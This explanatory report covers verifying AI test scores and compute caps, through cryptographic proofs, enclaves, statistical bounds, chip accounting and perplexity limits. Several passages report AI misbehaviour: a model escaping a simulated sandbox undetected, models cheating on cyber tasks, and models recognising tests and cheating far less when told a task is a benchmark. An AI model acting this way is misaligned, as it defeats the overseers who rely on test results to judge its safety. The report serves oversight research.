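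South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first demonstration that worked for many kinds of model. As with FlashProve, the developer commits to the weights, runs the model normally and makes the proofs afterwards. In their method, the developer makes a proof for each test answer.

The simplest way to turn these proofs into a certified score is to publish them all with the answers, so that anyone can calculate the score. Readers can also calculate other figures, and may find that a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does much worse on women or on people with dark skin. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the published answers. To avoid this, the developer can instead publish a single proof that all the separate proofs are valid, that they share a commitment, and that the marking rule,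 applied to the answers, gives the score S. This reveals only S, so any weakness on a particular group stays hidden unless the overseer also asked for that figure.

The commitment also connects the score to the model in service, because a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the committed model produced it. The challenge is meant to catch what South and colleagues call a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars passed emissions tests in the laboratory but polluted more on the road. In this scenario, a vendor trains a model for safety, which somewhat reduces its performance, reports that model's safety scores, and then serves a different model that performs better.

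Since proofs are expensive, South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers whose challenges succeed. They propose a reward of c/p, where c is the cost of a proof and p is the share of answers that customers challenge at random. That formula is right only if p is instead the chance that a challenged answer turns out to be false. If a customer pays $5 per challenge and the provider swaps the model for 1% of answers, the customer wins one challenge in a hundred on average and needs a reward of $500 to break even, however often they challenge.

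A fingerprint of the weights may not be enough to identify the product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When those safeguards block a request, a different model answers it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A score for the weights alone would not apply exactly to either product. An overseer who wants to know how Fable behaves needs a commitment to the whole system, including the filters and the rule for passing requests to other models.

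South and colleagues measured the cost of proving one output for each of eight small models, including these six:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 715 KB |
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
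| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The proving key is a file that the prover must hold in memory. Proving time and memory depend mainly on how many operations the model performs, and less on how many parameters it has. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but performs a quarter of the operations, and its proof took a twentieth of the time. The prover also pads the number of equations up to the next power of two, so nanoGPT's 9.4 million equations take as much time and memory as 16.8 million would.

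Each token a language model writes requires a new proof. Proving nanoGPT's one-token answers to even 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken one machine 32 days. Developers could split the work among many machines, but each would have to hold the 219-gigabyte key.

Provers have become much faster since then. At the speed Anthropic measured for FlashProve, one GPU could prove 1,000 full-length requests in about two and a half hours, for a model with 1.6 million times as many parameters as nanoGPT. The system of South and colleagues also needs public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Usually, many people contribute to the setup, which is safe as long as at least one of them deletes their share. Provers built on hash functions, like FlashProve, don't need this setup.

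Tests of *agents*, models that work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, mostly cannot be certified yet. They quickly exceed FlashProve's length limit. They also depend on what the tools return, so the proof has to cover the tools' behaviour or assume that a record of it is accurate. South and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem with HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs and the examiner runs them. To certify the score without revealing the programs, the developer would have to prove each token, the order of the tokens and the correct execution of the finished code.

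### Running the test inside a protected chip

Hardware that signs attestations can avoid most of this work. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for cases where the developer will not show its weights and the auditor will not show its questions. The prototype uses an *enclave*, an isolated and encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. An audit takes four steps.

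1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the image's fingerprint together with the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check that the fingerprint belongs to an image they trust. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
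4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the scoring program to the result. The statement goes into a public log.

Customers can later send questions to another enclave, which loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the question and the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

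The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model's weights were rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and the test used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
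| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Machine at the enclave's price, 8 cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needs a larger machine. Most of the overhead comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. By the paper's own prices, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's stated figure of 21.7 times is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that using GPUs with built-in protection would reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, compared with roughly 72 times for FlashProve. They note that the protected GPUs of the time could not yet work together on models too large for a single GPU.

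The rounding also matters to an overseer, because the 4-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points below the 16-bit one on MMLU. The protocol lets a developer audit the rounded model and deploy the original, with a signed statement that the rounded model came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues regard such an audit as a valid approximation, but the signature proves only where the rounded model came from, and the two models could differ in the behaviour the audit was meant to measure. Auditing the weights that customers will use is safer.

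Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype is also the cloud company that runs the machine. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to steal secrets from protected hardware or interfere with it, especially when the attacker has physical access. The parties can depend less on one vendor by running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can rely on whichever signature it trusts. But every enclave would have to hold the weights and questions, and a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

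Customers also have to trust the auditor, because they see only a fingerprint of the questions and a score, and cannot judge whether the questions were any good.

### Choosing the runs, the questions and the judge

A certified score, whether from a proof or protected hardware, does not show whether the developer left out unfavourable runs, whether the scoring program is accurate, whether the tests measure the danger, or whether the test inputs resemble real use. Better protocols help most with omitted runs.

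A model that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing a test of 100 randomly drawn questions without a failure. A developer who runs ten such tests has a 99% chance of getting at least one perfect score, and can publish only that result with a valid proof. To prevent this, the overseer can make the developer commit to the weights, the questions, the scoring program, the random numbers and the number of runs before the first run. The log should record when each run starts as well as when it ends. Schnabl and colleagues do not try to stop the host from interrupting an enclave, so an interrupted run could otherwise leave no record.

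Even this is not enough if the developer has the questions, because it could test versions of the model in private and register only one that passes. South and colleagues acknowledge that a model tuned to a benchmark would pass every cryptographic check. The auditor therefore has to keep the questions secret or draw them only after the developer has committed to the weights. The auditor should also count how many versions the developer submits, since each one is another chance to pass.

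A simple program can score multiple-choice answers, but checking answers for toxic language or dangerous advice often takes another model. The developer can commit to that model too and prove that it produced each score. Someone still has to measure how often those scores are wrong, usually by comparing them with people's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. AISI refined the monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had identified, but the monitor may still miss cases, so AISI calls its counts lower bounds.

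The scoring rule can also change the headline figure, even when the judge makes no errors. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) without setting off an alarm. It succeeded in 45% of its attempts, but this figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Over all runs, the success rate was about 16%. The 45% is the better measure of the model's ability, while the 16% better reflects how often it escaped undetected. A developer could prove either number, so the overseer needs to choose the scoring rule in advance.

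No protocol can establish that a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. AISI reports that it once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. A certified score of zero on that test would have been genuine but would have revealed nothing about the model's ability. Scores can also be too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. If the scoring program gives full marks for a solution the model got by cheating, the proof will confirm full marks.

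### What 10,000 passed tests establish

Even a well-chosen test with a perfect judge gives only statistical evidence. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and an auditor draws n inputs independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the test would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

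If a model has no failures in 10,000 tests, its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A popular model might answer a billion requests, and this bound would allow 300,000 failures among them. One failure in the tests would raise the bound to 4.7 in 10,000, and two would raise it to 6.3.

The auditor would need three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion. Proving three billion full-length requests at FlashProve's batch speed would take one GPU almost 900 years, or 10,000 GPUs about a month. A large developer could afford that, but the audit would also need three billion independent questions and a judge that catches every failure.

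The bound depends on how many failures the judge misses. If it misses a fifth of them, 10,000 results with no detected failures bound the true failure rate at 3.75 in 10,000. If it misses nine tenths, the bound is 30 in 10,000. Repetitive questions also weaken the result. Auditors often make large test sets by varying a small number of templates. If the model treats all variants of a template alike, 10,000 questions from 100 templates count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3%.

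The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the test never included, such as requests in a language the auditor didn't think of. The model could pass the test and still fail on every one of them. That alone would be ten million failures in a billion uses. People who want the model to misbehave will look for such inputs, and random sampling offers little protection against this.

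Auditors can narrow this gap by drawing test questions from real requests. As with spot checks, the provider would first commit to its log, and an enclave could then run the test without showing anyone what customers had written. The questions would match actual use, at least for the period the log covers.

### Tests that a model recognises

In the real Volkswagen case, the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so a fingerprint of it would have matched every time. The software detected the conditions of an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. Language models raise a similar problem when they detect that someone is probably testing them, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Even if a test question is typical of real use in its subject and wording, the model may detect something in the setting that customers' requests lack.

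AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, summarises tests that the institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, 凤凰网 reports, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

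Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company arrived at it. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states goes through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judging model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for the earlier model Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

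A model can suspect it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an older model, Mythos Preview, did this in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic also described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words. An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss some of the cases where it suspected one.

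We can apply the rule of three to these figures by assuming the worst case, in which a test reveals nothing about ordinary use once the model suspects it is being tested. If the model suspected this in 43% of 10,000 tests, only 5,700 would count, and zero failures in those would bound the failure rate at about 5 in 10,000. If it did in 96%, only 400 would count, and the bound would be 75 in 10,000. That would allow 7.5 million failures in a billion uses, 25 times as many as if all 10,000 tests counted.

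This worst case is probably too pessimistic for the 96%, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test during many ordinary requests, in which case the tests would still be representative. To find out, an overseer would need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use, and how much its failure rate changes when it does. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

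One small experiment suggests that describing a task as a test can greatly change how a model behaves. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer could publish a valid proof of the 7% rate even though the model cheats nearly five times as often on the same task without the added sentence. The 34% rate also comes from a test, and the rate in ordinary use could be different.

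Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the results of the company's alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not evaluation awareness, but the change illustrates that people at the company set such ratings by weighing test results against other evidence. A proof that every test score was genuine would not have established how much weight the results deserved.

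Overseers can partly avoid the problem by scoring real use instead of tests. They could extend the random spot checks described for FlashProve by having an enclave also grade the sampled answers. The model has no test to recognise, because the overseer chooses the sample only after the model has answered. The rule of three then applies to actual use in the period sampled. However, the overseer learns of a failure only after it has reached a customer. That may be acceptable for toxic language, but not for help with a biological weapon, where the first failure could be catastrophic.

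## Limits on computing power and on measured capability

Checks on real use reveal a failure only after it has reached someone. Some people therefore want developers to stop at a certain level of capability until overseers can better judge whether a model is safe. Such a limit needs a number that an outsider can check. The usual choice is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model itself, by how well it predicts text.

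Compute limits already appear in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures.

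### Accounting for chip-hours

A developer could in principle prove how many operations a particular training run took. But proofs about declared runs cannot establish that no run exceeded the cap, because the developer may have left some runs undeclared. Overseers have to rule those out by elimination. In *compute accounting*, the developer declares what its chips were doing, and the overseer confirms the declarations and calculates whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

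*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several tasks. The overseer must confirm that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules. It must also confirm that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so all the chips together can perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the overseer can account for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips, or 5 × 10²³ operations a month. A hidden run would need about 20 months to reach 10²⁵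 operations.

That margin depends heavily on the size of the fleet:

| Chips in the fleet | Share unaccounted for | Equivalent in chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 20 months |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 20 months |

The 40% is also only a typical figure. At the H100's theoretical peak, the 500 chips would need about eight months, or about four months in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak. An overseer who wants a guarantee should base the calculation on the peak.

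The cap needs a more exact definition than "10²⁵ operations". Someone has to decide whether later training of the same weights counts towards the total, and whether the operations another model used to generate the training data count too. Two developers who answer these questions differently could report very different totals for the same model.

### Confirming what the chips did

Accounting for chip-hours requires knowing how many chips there are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

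A less intrusive option is for each chip to sign replies to servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in a device somewhere else.

The operator also keeps a registry of jobs, with the chips and hours each one took. The overseer has a random sample of jobs re-run on a machine that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. As with spot checks on a model's answers, the operator must commit to its records before it learns which jobs were picked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The overseer receives only the hashes, but can later demand that the operator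 send the data behind any of them to a secure facility for checking.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with 96% probability, however many records there are. But in a fleet of a million chips, even 0.1% of the chip-hours could add up to 10²⁵ operations in ten months. The overseer should draw the sample in proportion to chip-hours, because otherwise an operator could hide one huge job among millions of tiny ones.

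A successful re-run shows that the job was real, but the registry may still overstate how long it took. If an operator lists 100 chip-hours for a job that needed only 80, every re-run will give the right result, and the operator will have 20 chip-hours free for something else. The overseer therefore needs to know how fast the job could have run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

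The taps also show how much of the scheme depends on equipment. Cankaya and colleagues designed them so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters let the operator see every bit that goes to the overseer, and the two sides jointly generate the random numbers the device needs. But the taps do not monitor what happens inside the data centre. They are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, which works only if inspectors make sure no other cable or transmitter can carry data out.

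Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange *gradients*, the corrections each chip has calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of gradients takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an answer to a customer needs only a few bytes per token. Over a one-megabyte-per-second link, a group of chips could send about 250,000 tokens a second, but sending a single set of gradients would take more than two days.

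Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak would need about six and a half years to reach 10²⁵ operations. The overseer needs access to the building but not to the operator's code. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit on connections.

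A *guarantee processor*, proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), could confirm much more. It would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that erases the secret keys if anyone tampers with it. It would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the chip and sign statements about them. The processors could combine their records into a single claim, such as that a model's training took fewer than X operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a larger model on a particular set of chips, though inspectors would still have to check for chips outside that set.

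| Method | Cryptographic part | Physical part | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | None, or signed location reports | Inspectors, cameras, control of the supply chain | Inspections possible now; location reports need more secure chips |
| Registry and re-runs | Commitments to the records | Taps on every cable, a machine both sides trust | Needs development; a shared trusted machine is a major obstacle |
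| Bandwidth limits | None | Control of cables and network equipment | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Guarantee processors | Signatures and encryption | Tamper-proof enclosures | Needs years of development |
| Outside sensors | None | Meters that the operator cannot alter | Coarse power metering available now; recognising workloads is experimental |

Estimates of how long guarantee processors would take to deploy vary. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build controls into new chips, and four more years before enough of those chips are in use. The H100 already counts its operations, but its makers designed the counters for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware.

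Cryptography can make the records impossible to change later and keep their contents private. Connecting a record to a chip always takes something physical, such as a camera, a tap or an enclosure. Hidden data centres are harder to check because they contain none of the overseer's equipment. For these, Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These methods are available now, but their effectiveness is hard to predict.

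### Detecting training from a chip's supply current

Electricity meters can show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. In April, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Kimpson (2026) has since tested a more precise method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Using a coil around the cable, Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a GPU while it was idle, answering requests or training a model.

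The detector learned only from the activity permitted in this experiment, idle time and inference, and flagged anything that looked different. It therefore did not need examples of forbidden training or of the ways an operator might disguise it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

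By the rule of three, 188 detections without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.6%, and this bound applies only to episodes like those in the test. The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. At one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is too little data to estimate the rate well. An overseer could ignore alarms that do not recur, but someone would have to measure how many real violations that would miss.

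The detector also depends on a complete and uncontaminated recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the mistake was obvious because the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Contamination can go unnoticed. If the operator trains a model while the overseer is recording supposedly permitted work, the detector may learn to treat training as normal and miss it later, without raising any alarms on permitted work.

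Like the warhead inspectors' reference object, the recording needs independent authentication. The overseer could re-run the jobs declared during the recording to confirm that the chip was doing inference. The current measurements would then also need the registry and the trusted machine.

### Stopping all training, or only large runs

Kimpson's detector treats all training as forbidden. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this kind of check *inference-only verification* because it is meant to establish that chips are used only to run permitted models. *Training verification* checks that training stays within agreed rules, such as a compute cap. Lui describes it as arguably more technically demanding, but it lets some training continue.

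Cryptography can help sooner with inference-only verification, because proofs of inference already exist. Anthropic says FlashProve might be used to check compliance with pacing requirements, which are agreed limits on the speed of AI development. For now, overseers would have to rely on samples of answers. Training verification also needs trustworthy records of how a model was trained. Lui supports work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it almost entirely.

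Simple physical measures might be enough to halt AI training temporarily. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a partly trained model is lost before anyone can copy all of it elsewhere. It also suggests recomputing outputs so that almost no data can be hidden in them. The post argues that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year, if it is possible at all. This estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the research required.

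For now, an agreement to pause training would probably mean turning the chips off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy and that a pause today would have to rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let data centres reopen for customers while training stayed paused.

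### Which research makes models more capable

A cap on training runs does not limit the research that developers do between them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if only the runs are delayed, better methods will still accumulate. Capability could then jump when training resumes, and other developers could steal the methods. Lifland prefers to limit the share of compute that goes into AI research, for example to 10%.

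For this, companies would have to publish regular reports on how they use their compute, and outside auditors would have to verify them. The auditors would need to confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as reported, which requires someone to decide what each research project is for. They would also need to confirm that there is no other compute they can't see, which is compute accounting again.

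*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company might report its use of compute. The company logs every job and converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. Software and people then sort the jobs into categories. In an example for a company that isn't slowing down, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 21%, and about a tenth of that 21% also produces training data. Misuse filters and other research take 4% each, and 7% of the compute is idle. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

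Under the proposed dividing rule, compute counts as "capabilities" if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Suppose researchers use a thousand chips to find out why a model loses track of its instructions during long tasks. They want to prevent accidents, but the results would also help the company build a more capable model. All of that compute would count as capabilities research.

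If overseers applied the rule literally, very little research would fall outside it, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is usually more useful too. Dean and Larsen define the other category less strictly, as research with "minimal" effects on capabilities. They admit that it is hard to define the category crisply and say the exact line isn't very important, as long as companies cannot use compute outside the capabilities category to make large capability gains. Someone still has to judge which effects are minimal and which gains are large.

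A company could prove that a particular classifier sorted its logs and that the jobs labelled as capabilities research used 20% of its compute. The proof would still be valid if the company had trained the classifier to label every doubtful project as safety research. To expose such mislabelling, Dean and Larsen want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of that compute was really capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project with 96% probability. Readers would then have to recognise it from the company's description.

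Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but not to tell 20% from 24%. The reports also could not enforce a cap on single training runs, because 6% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks.

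### Perplexity

A limit on capability itself would avoid the need to sort research projects. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on successive limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and cross each one only after meeting a stated condition.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

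L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

is its average loss, also known as *log-perplexity*, and its perplexity is e^L. A lower value means better predictions.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Their product is 1/16, so L = (ln 16)/4 = ln 2, or about 0.69, and the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Good predictions also allow a text to be stored in less space. A suitable code could use this model's predictions to store the four tokens in 1, 2, 1 and 0 bits, which is why Pachocki describes training a language model as training a compressor.

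overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values Pachocki gave for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as in the example with four tokens.

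All of this can be computed exactly, so a developer could prove it. The public statement would contain the limit and commitments to the weights and the test text. The relation would be that running these weights over this text and averaging the losses gives a result at or above the limit. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving a million tokens would take one GPU about two and a half hours, although someone would first have to add the loss calculation.

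The specification has to fix several details, including how much of the preceding text the model sees. The measurement also depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8, and only the second falls below a minimum of 0.9. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Developers would also need a common test text, since each currently tests on its own code.

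Even a perfect specification leaves two further gaps. First, a developer close to the limit would want its model to predict badly, so it could submit a weaker model than the one its product is based on. The overseer therefore also needs evidence of how the product was trained. Second, a proof about one model does not cover a better one that the developer has not declared. To rule out an undeclared model, the overseer has to account for the developer's chips.

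### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki's main argument is that surprising new capabilities mostly come from better compression. If so, perplexity can signal them before anyone knows what they are or how to test for them. This would also work no matter how much of the research AI does. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often and to become harder to monitor, which adds to the appeal of a measure that doesn't depend on behavioural tests.

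Perplexity can also reflect progress that a compute cap misses. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in its models' losses in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone. The staff member says a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

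Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, describes them.

The first is that perplexity measures a model after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared several models' loss with their score on a capability index called AECI:

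| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

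Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the figure by setting up the training or formatting the test differently. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much the first problem matters. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a limit is in place. Developers with no other way to improve their models would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, and progress could then slow by less than half.

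Given Kaplan's evidence, perplexity is a poor limit on its own, but it remains useful alongside others, and Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements". Kaplan wants developers to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what overseers worry about but harder to specify, and the first two rely on evaluations that a model may recognise. Adding them gives an overseer more relevant evidence, but less of it can be proved exactly.

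Pachocki's condition for passing a limit raises the same difficulty. Developers would wait until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A machine can check that a model's log-perplexity is 0.69, but people have to judge whether a new monitoring method is good enough.

### How closely the limits track danger

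Even a perfectly enforced compute cap shows only that no training run on the covered chips used more than the permitted number of operations. This is evidence of safety to the extent that dangerous models need more operations than that. The evidence weakens as training methods improve. If researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a quarter of the compute, a model that used to take 4 × 10²⁵ operations will fit under a cap of 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart chose compute as a proxy partly because the field did not understand AI safety well enough to use a more direct goal.

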